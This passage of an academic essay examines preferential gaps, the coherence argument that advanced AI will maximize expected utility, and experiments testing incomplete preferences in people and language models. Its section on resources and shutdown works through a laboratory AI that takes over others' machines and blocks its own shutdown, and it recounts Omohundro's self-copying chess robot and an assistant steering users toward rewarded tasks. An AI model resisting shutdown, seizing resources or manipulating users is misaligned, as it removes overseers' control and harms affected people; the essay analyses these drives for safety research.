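Thornley replies that it depends on what we mean by a preference. If an agent prefers X to Y whenever it reliably chooses X over Y, then the graduate who has given up A does form a preference for B over A−. But we might also require the agent to shift probability from Y to X whenever it can. After giving up A, suppose she chooses between two lotteries over A− and B, the first with a 50 per cent chance of A− and the second with a 60 per cent chance. If she preferred B to A−, independence would require her to choose the first. But a lottery with a chance p of A− is worth 4 + 1.5p on one of her utility functions and 6 − 2.5p on the other, so she prefers A to the lottery only if p is at least 0.8. Both lotteries fall below that threshold, so the policy permits either, and she has no preference between them. She could end up with A− after turning down A, but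 only by taking a gamble that was not worse than A when she took it.

Another suggestion is that the agent behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before the first choice and then maximized it. In the graduate's tree, u₁ would have her keep A, u₂ would have her swap once and keep B, and neither would lead to A−. This fits her behaviour well, but not in every case. Offered A, B and the sure job worth 4.5 on both functions, she can take the job without going against her preferences, although no weighting of u₁ and u₂ ranks it first. If she can also toss a coin between A and B, she must turn the job down, because she prefers the toss. More generally, if an agent ranks lotteries by all its utility functions, can randomize freely and picks an undominated plan, that plan is the best on some weighting of its utilities.

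This does not mean that the agent has one utility function all along. In an example adapted from Petersen's replies to critics, the graduate can have A, A+ or B, and may take either A+ or B. The next day, she is unexpectedly offered A+, B or B+, and may take either A+ or B+. A single complete ranking that permits both A+ and B on the first day must treat them as equally good. Since she prefers B+ to B, she would then have to prefer B+ to A+ as well, and could not take A+ on the second day. We could reproduce her behaviour only by letting her draw a new utility function whenever she faces a new problem.

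The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this defence only moves the point at which the gap in the agent's preferences closes to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete, and he does not think it helps that nobody knew in advance which plan it would pick. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. We can predict where the mule will end up once it starts walking towards the hay, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. It had no objection to either plan when it chose, and it would not have given anything up to make one more likely than the other. Wentworth is right that the plan fixes what the agent will do within the tree, and Petersen is right that this doesn't reveal a preference, since the plan does not settle what the agent would do in a different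 tree.

If the agent cannot foresee its options, its past choices can restrict it more. Suppose it takes B, thinking its only choice is between A and B, and is then offered A−. A version of the rule that looks back over everything it could have had requires it to keep B, although it has a gap between B and A−. Petersen proves that this effect is limited. If new choices bring no new outcomes, the agent's choices between unranked outcomes stay open. If they do bring new outcomes, its choice stays open between at least as many outcomes as there are separate classes, where options in the same class are all ranked against one another and options in different classes never are. An agent that never ranks any legal career against any musical one has two classes, so the best career of each kind stays open to it. But the proof assumes that if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is comparable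 with Z. The graduate does not satisfy this, because she ranks the much better legal career, A++, above both A and B but cannot rank A against B. Raz's careers are similar, since a brilliant clarinettist's career beats a dismal legal one. So the bound applies to agents that never rank one kind of good against another, and not to those that motivate the small-improvement argument.

### Gaining by committing in advance

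A stronger argument that preference gaps close is that the agent itself has a reason to close them. Wentworth once thought that a system with such gaps could avoid dominated strategies indefinitely, and compared it to a committee in which every member has a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023), he and David Lorell argue that the committee does better if it commits in advance to a more complete ranking. In their example, the two of them must share a pizza. They get three offers to swap it for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. The two columns of probabilities assume that they start with cheese, the worst option, and that each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings.

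| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance without a contract | Chance with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 26.4% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so as a pair they leave anchovy unranked against the other two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they allowed both swaps, they could go from mushroom to pepperoni, and both would be better off.

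John and David have to balance their concessions, though. Before the last offer, they have a 16 per cent chance of holding mushroom and a 20 per cent chance of holding anchovy. If both always made concessions on that offer, they would lose anchovy more often than they gained it. So they sign a contract under which, on the last offer, John always accepts anchovy in place of mushroom and David accepts pepperoni in place of anchovy with a probability of 0.8. The chance of gaining anchovy is then 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032, and the chance of losing it is 0.20 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Overall, 3.2 percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises both expected utilities by 0.032.

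Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any agent that prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. Such an agent can add preferences at random, with suitable probabilities, to shift probability from the worse option to the better one without changing the chance of the third. An agent with no such trio of options already has preferences that a utility function can represent. They conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will end up maximizing utility, unless the parties fail to agree on a contract.

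Thornley replies that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. The agent in that paper looks at each swap in isolation and refuses it unless every utility function favours it, much as Bewley's investor stays with the status quo. Suppose the graduate holds A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+. If she judges each swap this way, she refuses the first and keeps A, although she could have had A+. If she considers the whole tree, she plans to end with either A+ or B, without having to rank law against music.

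This answers the argument when the agent knows which offers are coming, but the pizza example also involves chance. A pair that planned ahead for the last offer would see that some plans are better for both of them than using their vetoes, and would choose one. The contract is such a plan. It is also the best plan for a single agent that counts David's utility twice and John's once, since mushroom is then worth 4 and both anchovy and pepperoni are worth 7. So by planning ahead, the pair would behave like a utility maximizer on that offer, as Wentworth and Lorell predict.

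The contract is an improvement only if the pair judge it as a lottery. It never brings them a pizza that they both prefer to the one they would otherwise have had. It sometimes gives them anchovy instead of mushroom and sometimes pepperoni instead of anchovy, and in both cases they leave the two pizzas unranked. An agent that compares options state by state, like the graduate who may take the unsweetened box, therefore has no reason to sign. This is a weak defence, because most of the arguments about sealed boxes favour the lottery view, but an agent does not have to accept that view merely because it leaves some prizes unranked.

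The gain also depends on forecasts. If the last offer were certain to be pepperoni, David would lose 0.16 on average under the contract and John would gain 0.32. If they disagreed about which offers were likely, there might be no contract probabilities that both found attractive, though Wentworth and Lorell suggest that they could bet with each other or buy insurance. They also acknowledge that their agents are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. This makes most sense if someone else, such as a designer, sets the agents' preferences in advance. If the agents learn more over time, they would need to commit to a policy for responding to news instead of a fixed ranking. None of these remedies helps with options that nobody has thought of, since a contract cannot balance the chances of swaps that the parties do not expect.

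Even if David and John agree on the forecasts, many contracts would improve on the vetoes. If John always gives way and David gives way with probability q, David gains 0.064 − 0.04q and John gains 0.08q − 0.032. Any q between 0.4 and 1 leaves neither worse off, but David wants it low and John wants it high, so they might fail to agree and keep their vetoes. A single agent whose set consists of David's and John's utility functions has nobody to bargain with, but it has a gap between any two of these contracts. It has to pick one without preferring it to the others, just as the graduate has to pick a career.

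## The argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

AI safety researchers have predicted since 2007 that advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximizers, whether or not anyone designs them to. Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion about the pizza-sharing pair is a recent version of this prediction. The usual case for it is the coherence argument, which runs as follows.

1. According to certain theorems, an agent that we cannot represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
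2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximizing expected utility.

No agent with a preferential gap has such a representation, so the argument implies that advanced agents will have no gaps.

### Omohundro's vulnerabilities and drives

Steve Omohundro, whose company was trying to build self-improving AI, argued that advanced AI will maximize expected utility in a paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), and a talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). Earlier theorists had started from axioms that they thought a rational agent should accept. Omohundro doubted that a system with a complicated history would obey any particular list of axioms, and thought it more convincing to show that breaking them wastes resources. All physical and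 computational work uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He called anything that uses up these resources without benefiting the agent a vulnerability. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and fuel driving in circles.

Evolution makes animals behave sensibly in the situations their ancestors met, but it can leave them vulnerable in new ones. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew into it for hours a day for a month. He argues that a self-improving system would look for its vulnerabilities in advance and remove them, and concludes that all such systems would end up with a utility function and a set of probabilities, however they began.

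Omohundro described the result as "devices for converting resources into expected utility", and derived several "drives" from this. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so the system will try to acquire them, use them efficiently and find new ways to reach its goals with them. It will also try to survive. A chess program can't win games once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if its programmer never considered the possibility. It will also protect its utility function, because a version of itself with different goals would do things that are bad by its present ones. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) warned that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would break into other machines to copy itself and would acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He accepted that an explicit goal could override a drive, though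 the system would then do less well on its other goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, on the website Arbital. He argued that many theorems, proved from different starting points, lead to expected utility, and that an agent whose behaviour cannot be viewed as maximizing expected utility must be giving up something it wants and getting nothing in return.

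The prediction shaped AI safety research. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, if every advanced system will maximize some utility function, any way of making AI safe has to work for a utility maximizer. Researchers therefore tried to find the right function for a system to maximize, or to limit the damage a maximizer could do.

### What the theorems prove

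In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley, writing as EJT, argued that none of the results people had cited for the first premise supports it.

| Result | What it establishes | Role of completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent is representable as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. | One of the axioms |
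| Savage | A similar result, in which the agent's preferences also determine its probabilities. | One of the axioms |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability. | Concerns beliefs, not preferences between outcomes |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions have the same structure as probabilities. | Concerns beliefs, not preferences between outcomes |
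| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero. | Assumed at the start |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. They don't show that an agent that violates an axiom will suffer losses. The LessWrong post *Why you must maximize expected utility* explicitly adds a separate argument for following the axioms, based on a money pump. But a money pump needs further assumptions about how the agent chooses, and these may be false.

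Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses. Suppose someone gives rain a 60 per cent chance and no rain a 60 per cent chance too. She will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it does not, so she spends £1.20 to get £1. This shows that her beliefs are faulty, but not that she must rank a legal career against a musical one. It doesn't show that she needs exact probabilities either, unless she must buy and sell each ticket at a single price. Nobody can trap Bewley's investor this way, because her selling price for a ticket is higher than her buying price.

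The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise. Suppose someone must decide what to take on a walk without knowing whether it will rain.

| Choice | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 8 | 6 |
| Raincoat | 4 | 7 |
| Neither | 2 | 10 |

If she tosses a coin to decide between taking the umbrella and taking neither, her average utility is 5 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry. The coin toss beats the raincoat in both kinds of weather, so the raincoat is dominated. No probability of rain makes the raincoat the best choice either, because the umbrella is best above 40 per cent and taking neither is best below that. To prove the general result, we plot each choice as a point, with one axis for its utility in each kind of weather. The undominated choices lie on the outer edge of the plot, and the slope of a straight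 line touching the edge at a choice gives probabilities that make that choice best.

The plot requires a single number for each choice in each kind of weather, so the theorem assumes that the walker already ranks all the results. If she leaves staying dry and having her hands free unranked, the proof does not apply. For an agent with a set of utility functions, a similar plot has one axis for each combination of weather and utility function. This leads to the result from the previous section that an undominated plan is best on some weighting of the agent's utilities. The result constrains the agent's plans, but it does not require the agent to use the same weighting in its next decision.

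Omohundro's own proof, which Smith (2008) summarizes in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, is a direct argument for the first premise. It first shows that an agent with cyclic preferences loses resources by going round the cycle. It then considers an agent that will pay more for a lottery than the average value of its prizes. A bookie can sell the agent the lottery, draw the prize, buy the prize back at its ordinary price, and repeat this until the agent runs out of money.

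Thornley objects that the first step rules out only cycles. The graduate's strict preferences contain no cycle, yet she leaves A and B unranked, so an agent can pass this test without a complete ranking. The second step has a similar weakness, because the bookie needs a single price at which the agent will both buy and sell. Thornley adds that Omohundro ignored continuity. Omohundro's argument about lotteries simplified one by the economist Jerry Green, who had assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence.

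Gustafsson's book fills some of these gaps with a money pump for completeness, but it appeared long after most of the writing on coherence, and an agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids the pump. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Even if they did, the argument for continuity would not establish a sure loss. Someone who violates continuity might, for example, pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still pay a penny when the chance is one in a trillion. This may be foolish, but the penny still buys her a lower chance of disaster.

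### Replies to Thornley

One reply in the discussion below Thornley's post is that its title is wrong, since the theorems exist and have something to do with coherence. A critic compared the title to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem do not hold for every voting system. Thornley answered that people may call whatever they like a coherence theorem, but that on any definition, either the first premise is false or it no longer supports the conclusion. He is right that the coherence argument needs the claim about dominated strategies, and the critics did not produce a theorem that proves that claim without assuming completeness.

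Other critics think completeness is a mild assumption. They suggest that expected-utility maximizers may be a simple and natural kind of agent, and that an agent with a gap in some trivial part of its preferences would hardly differ from a maximizer. Thornley replies that an agent may have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that with many gaps it may behave quite differently from a maximizer. One reader found it hard to imagine an advanced system tossing a coin between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album instead of working out which was more valuable, since the extra computation would take few resources and the stakes may be high. This is a reason to expect fewer gaps, but some could remain, because a system may think the matter through and find that nothing it cares about settles how to weigh the two.

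Another reply is that decision theory treats agents as black boxes. If an agent's behaviour fits a utility function, it makes no difference how the agent represents its preferences internally. Thornley answers with the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. It has wasted its money if its preferences are about flavours, but it may have got exactly what it wanted if they are about sequences of trades. So we can use the coherence argument to predict this agent's behaviour only if we first say what its preferences are about. Its choices in a small-improvement test can then also be evidence of a preferential gap.

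Yudkowsky replied that the important question is whether an agent plays dominated strategies, not whether a utility function can represent it. He asked for a concrete example of an agent whose actions are incoherent but not dominated, and compared Thornley's position to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and described a powerful agent that prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. Yudkowsky asked what such an agent would do. The graduate in the previous section is a partial answer, since she always takes A+ over A, may refuse to swap B for A+, and never ends up with A− when she could have kept A.

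But she faces toy problems with a handful of known options. Readers suggested more realistic systems, such as one for which a complete ranking would take too much computation, one that learns human values along with their gaps, and one that always takes a default action in unfamiliar situations, but none of them worked out the details. Yudkowsky's demand therefore has some force against the claim that capable systems are likely to have gaps, though it doesn't show that they can't have them.

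### Whether training and competition would remove gaps

The second premise is about what advanced systems will be like, while Gustafsson's arguments are about what rationality requires. Someone could agree with him that gaps are irrational and still expect AI systems to have them, since people do. Gaps might also disappear during training even if they are rational.

Developers will put great effort into making advanced systems competent, and being exploitable sounds like a form of incompetence. Adam Bales nevertheless argues, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, that behaving as an expected-utility maximizer has limited benefits and can have considerable drawbacks. Company boards face strong competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then each option loses a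 vote to another. Presumably, boards keep voting this way because nobody exploits the cycles or because voting has other advantages. An exploiter has to know an agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods in question. Someone who meets these conditions could often use lies or threats instead, and complete preferences don't protect against those.

An agent could also put the effort of making its preferences coherent into something more useful, such as learning more about financial markets. Perfect coherence may not even be achievable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Modibo Camara's result that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent with realistic computing power can choose in a way that satisfies the axioms of rational choice. Such an agent could at best approximately maximize its utility.

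Bales also argues that an AI with cyclic preferences has a reason not to give its successor a ranking without cycles, because the successor would pay to reverse some swaps that the original system wanted to make. This argument does not apply to gaps in preferences. If the graduate designed a successor that always preferred law to music, it might swap the music career B for a slightly worse legal career, but she has no preference between those two, so she would not object. A system therefore has less reason to protect its gaps than its cycles, and on the lottery view, the contract that Wentworth and Lorell describe may give it a reason to close them.

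Omohundro's story about the bird is also relevant to present-day systems, because training changes what a system does in the situations that occur during training, much as evolution does for animals. Training would penalize the graduate's double swap only if some tasks offered her such a sequence, and she could avoid the penalty by learning to refuse the second swap instead of learning to rank law against music. Omohundro's prediction is more plausible for a system that examines its own preferences and searches for every weakness, but even that system would find that it can avoid the loss while leaving the options unranked.

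Training could still remove gaps for a different reason. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as it can, usually scores every outcome with a single number, and any two numbers can be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the common methods for training AI on human judgements assume that a score of this kind can describe people's preferences. A system that came to care only about that score would have complete preferences, whether or not incomplete ones would have left it open to exploitation. But this would result from how its developers chose to train it, and they could choose differently.

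The second premise therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the coherence argument draws. Training and competition will tend to remove pointless losses that a system actually encounters and can easily avoid. This pressure works strongly against cyclic preferences that others can exploit, but a system can respond to it and still leave some options unranked.

### Resources and shutdown when gaps remain

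Even if advanced systems have gaps in their preferences, they may have the drives that Omohundro described. An agent with a set of utility functions strictly prefers any option that scores higher on all of them, so it prefers having more resources if they would help on every function.

Suppose an AI system runs calculations for a laboratory. It values completed tasks and dislikes disrupting other people's work, but it has no exact exchange rate between them. It therefore has a set of utility functions, each equal to the number of completed tasks minus *w* times the amount of disruption, for some *w* between 0.1 and 2. It can leave other people's machines alone, which is worth 0, or take some over to complete five more tasks.

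| Machines to take over | Disruption | Value if w = 0.1 | Value if w = 2 | Compared with leaving them alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 5 | 5 | preferred |
| In occasional use | 2 | 4.8 | 1 | preferred |
| In constant use | 10 | 4 | −15 | unranked |

The system is undecided about how much disruption matters, but it still prefers to take over machines that people use occasionally. It can also prefer to block a shutdown. If it would lose 20 tasks by being shut down, accepting the shutdown is worth −20 on every utility function. Blocking it with a disruption of 3 is worth between −6 and −0.3, so the system prefers to block. If blocking required a disruption of 15, the value of blocking would range from −30 to −1.5, and the system would have no preference between blocking and accepting.

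Gaps therefore reduce the number of cases in which a system must seek resources or resist shutdown, but they don't remove the drives. A gap also doesn't forbid either option, so the system may still take over the machines in constant use, as an expected-utility maximizer with *w* fixed at 0.1 would. Bewley's inertia rule would prevent this, because under it the system leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. But inertia is a separate rule, and its effect on shutdown depends on whether the status quo is that the system keeps running or that its operator stays in control.

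Complete preferences do not guarantee these drives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that we can describe even an "agent" that does nothing as maximizing utility, because a utility function can give its highest value to doing nothing. To predict that an advanced system will seek resources, we need to know something about its goals, such as whether more resources would help it achieve them. Omohundro's argument about drives assumes that they would, but does not require the system to rank all its options.

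Gaps in an agent's preferences can remove an unwanted incentive if they are in the right places. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 1 for each document it summarizes and 0.3 for each research question it answers. If it maximizes its total reward over the day, it has a reason to steer its user towards asking for summaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving such a system complete preferences only among histories in which it receives the same requests at the same times, leaving all other pairs of histories unranked. It would then do each task as well as it could and would not prefer one sequence of requests to another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into systems at scale. The designers would also have to decide what the assistant does when it has no preference, because a gap alone would not stop it from steering the user.

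## Telling a gap from indifference in people and in AI systems

An agent with a gap in its preferences can still pick an option, as an indifferent agent can, so a single choice does not show whether the agent has a gap or is indifferent. Designers who want a system to leave certain options unranked need a test that distinguishes the two, as does anyone who predicts that advanced systems will rank everything. The test has to involve several choices or let the agent respond in some way other than choosing.

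### What choices can reveal

In 2006 the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok worked out which patterns of choice reveal indecision and which reveal indifference. Their theory starts from the options a person finds acceptable on each menu. The graduate prefers A+, the improved legal career, to the original, A, and ranks neither against the musical career, B.

| Menu | What the graduate finds acceptable | What she would accept if she were indifferent between A and B |
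|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| B, A+ | B or A+ | A+ |
| A, B, A+ | B or A+ | A+ |

In standard choice theory, if two options are both acceptable on one menu, then on any larger menu either both are acceptable or neither is. The graduate breaks this rule, because A and B are both acceptable on the first menu but, of the two, only B is acceptable on the last. Eliaz and Ok propose a weaker rule, under which an option can be unacceptable only if the menu contains an acceptable option that makes it unacceptable on every menu where both appear. The graduate obeys this rule, since she never accepts A when she could have A+.

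Someone who is indifferent between A and B treats them alike on every menu, while someone who leaves them unranked treats them differently when a third option beats one but not the other. Without such an option, the two attitudes lead to the same choices.

Applying the theory requires knowing every option a person would accept, but she takes only one career. Asking her repeatedly helps only if she varies her choices, and she may always take B out of habit. Experimenters therefore let people put off a choice, pay to avoid it or leave it to chance. An indifferent person who expects to stay indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay, because either option suits her equally well now, but an undecided person may pay for time to make up her mind.

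### Experiments with people

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer used this idea in an experiment on choices between lotteries, in which people could postpone committing at a small cost. They concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. However, a person whose preferences are complete today may also pay for a delay because she expects them to change.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl tested Bewley's theory in a study published in 2019. Participants chose between a bet with known chances and a bet with unknown chances, or left the decision to a random device. Bewley's investor, who thinks the probability of an event lies between 0.4 and 0.6, prefers a ticket with a known 70 per cent chance of winning to a ticket on the event, and prefers the ticket on the event to one with a known 30 per cent chance. When the known chance is between 40 and 60 per cent, she ranks neither ticket above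 the other, so she may use the device throughout that range. By contrast, someone with complete preferences who likes winning is indifferent at only one known chance. In the study, a substantial number of participants used the device at several known chances.

But some people with complete preferences like to randomize, an explanation Cettolin and Riedl also considered. Suppose a person judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning. A bet on the investor's event and a bet against it each have a lowest chance of 40 per cent, but if she tosses a coin to choose between them, she wins half the time whatever the probability of the event. She strictly prefers the toss to either bet, so her preferences have no gap here. She should also be willing to pay for the toss, while someone who can't rank the bets need not be.

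Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people say directly that they could not rank two gambles. They paid participants according to preferences estimated from their rankings, which gave participants a reason to answer carefully. About 40 per cent said at least once that they could not rank a pair, though they did not say so often. They reported about as much incompleteness when the probabilities were known as when they were not, which suggests that they were unsure more about what they wanted than about what was likely. When Nielsen and Rigotti made them choose, they answered less consistently and reversed more of their preferences. If such indirect evidence is counted, up to 98 per cent of participants had some incompleteness. The 40 per cent is a safer estimate of how many people recognise a gap, because inconsistent choices can also come from carelessness.

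### Decisiveness in language models

Most experiments on language models force a choice. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each prompt described two events and asked which the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The study repeated the questions with the options in both orders and calculated how often each model chose each option.

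They then fitted a random utility model, in which an option's utility varies from one choice to the next around an average. If option X has average μ_X and variance σ_X², the probability of choosing X over Y is

Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, is 50 per cent at zero and approaches 100 per cent for large positive numbers. The larger models fitted this pattern better. They also chose more decisively, answered more consistently when the wording changed, and had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled trios.

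Mazeika and colleagues interpret the growing decisiveness as a form of emerging completeness, though they caution that it might reflect random arrangements instead of coherent preferences. But an agent can be decisive without having complete preferences, and the reverse. An agent that is indifferent between all 500 events has complete preferences but no decisiveness, while an agent that has no preferences and always takes whichever event comes first in the alphabet is perfectly decisive and never chooses in a cycle. The paper describes a preferential gap as a missing link between two outcomes, but a prompt that allows only "A" or "B" produces a link for every pair.

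### What a forced choice could show

Forced choices can still provide evidence of a gap if the experimenter compares several of them. The table shows how often three kinds of chooser would take each career.

- The first has a single utility function plus random noise. A and B are equally good, and the noise is such that the chooser takes A+ over an equally good alternative to A three times in four.
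- The second is the graduate, if she settles unranked choices by giving salary a weight drawn at random between a quarter and three quarters.
- The third has the same preferences as the graduate but tosses a coin whenever two careers are unranked.

| Choice | Single noisy utility | Gap, random weight | Gap, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A+ over B | 75% | 75% | 50% |
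| A+ over A | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| From A, A+ and B together | A 20%, A+ 60%, B 20% | A 0%, A+ 75%, B 25% | A 0%, A+ 50%, B 50% |

If sweetening A to A+ raises its share of choices against B from 50 to 75 per cent, that does not show that the chooser was indifferent between A and B. A better test compares how often A+ beats A with how often it beats B. If A and B have the same utility and the same noise, the two rates should be equal. If A+ always beats A but beats B less often, a single noisy utility does not explain the choices.

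The graduate's choices violate a condition that economists call strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, the condition requires it to choose X over Z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The graduate always chooses A+ over A and chooses A over B half the time, so the condition requires her to choose A+ over B every time, but she does so only three times in four. Counting cycles would miss this violation because her choices never form one.

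A flexible enough model can hide a gap by reproducing a small-improvement case without one. The model in *Utility Engineering* lets each option have its own variance. Suppose A has an average of 0 and A+ an average of 1, both with a variance of 0.1, while B has an average of 0 and a variance of 9.9. The model then predicts that A+ beats A 99 per cent of the time but beats B only 62 per cent of the time. To detect the gap, the experimenter has to sweeten B as well. The model predicts that B+, with an average of 1 and B's variance, beats B only 59 per cent of the time, whereas the graduate always takes B+ over B.

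Even a thorough experiment of this kind can't distinguish a gap from a hidden ranking. Suppose there is a correct weight for salary, and the graduate misjudges it a little differently each time. Her choices would match the second column exactly, because her errors would affect A and A+ in the same way and cancel out when she compares them. More information or more time to think should shrink such errors, but a chooser who remains undecided may still be unable to find the correct weight.

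### How many trials it takes

Random variation is a further difficulty when the sweetening is small. Suppose a sweetening shifts the log-odds of choosing A over B by 0.2. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.) A noisily indifferent chooser then takes the sweetened option 55 per cent of the time, while one that settles unranked choices with a coin takes it 50 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the experimenter needs about

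((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780 trials.

| Shift in log-odds | Share choosing the sweetened option | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 3,100 |
| 0.2 | 55% | about 780 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 130 |
| 1 | 73% | about 35 |

This assumes that the unsweetened choice is exactly even. If the experimenter has to measure that too, detecting a shift of 0.2 requires about 1,560 trials with the sweetening and as many without it. Larger sweeteners need fewer trials, but one that is too large will take the option out of the gap. The 780 trials can distinguish indifference only from coin-tossing, not from the random weights in the second column.

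A researcher who can read a language model's next-word probabilities does not need to sample its answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a one-word answer as a choice governed by a random utility model, so the log-odds directly measure a difference in utility. Two readings are then enough to detect a shift of 0.2 in the log-odds. But changing the wording can also shift the log-odds, so the researcher needs to test many wordings.

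The same paper checks for continuity by gradually changing one option from worse than a reference option to better and looking for the point where the log-odds cross zero. A system with a gap could pass this check, because log-odds that rise smoothly from negative to positive must be zero somewhere, whether or not the system is indifferent there. The paper's comparison of two-option and larger menus is more useful for finding gaps. A single stable utility implies that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. In the table above, adding A+ to the menu leaves the noisy chooser's odds between A and B even, but both choosers with gaps stop choosing A.

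### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. The models compared 50 items in each of four categories, choosing which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and in both orders.

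In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than a single utility function with the same noise for every item could explain. They remained when the wording and order were held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. *Utility Engineering*, by contrast, found few cycles. The results differ partly because the two studies tested different models and questions, and partly because strong stochastic transitivity is stricter than the absence of cycles.

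Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several complete orderings, drawn at random, with some chance of a purely random answer. This model often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. They summarize each result by an effective number of orderings, which is 1 when a single ordering has all the weight.

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | City populations | Half-lives |
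|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |

The graduate who draws a random weight is a chooser of this kind, but the factual questions give reason for caution about interpreting disagreement between orderings as a gap. Only one ranking of cities by population is correct, so if OLMo's answers fit nearly five orderings, the explanation is presumably patchy knowledge, not conflicting values. The method can't distinguish between these two explanations for a set of moral answers. In simulations, the fitting procedure was also less reliable with five orderings than with up to four, so the highest figures are the least certain. The researchers claim only that the models behave as if they had several orderings.

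They also report that language models often refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, or say that they are picking at random. A refusal might be better evidence of a gap than a forced answer, but a model may refuse because its developers trained it to avoid the subject.

A further problem with asking a model for its own attitude is that it may not recognise a gap even in someone else's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models other agents' incomplete preferences and asks about pairs left unranked. The correct answer is that the agent can't decide, but the models almost never gave it, even when the description was in ordinary language and listed only the relevant agent's preferences. Sometimes a model acknowledged that nothing linked the two options and still committed to one of them, at a rate of 0.40 for Gemini 2.5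 Pro and 0.13 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. So a model that never reports a gap may have none, or may be bad at recognising one.

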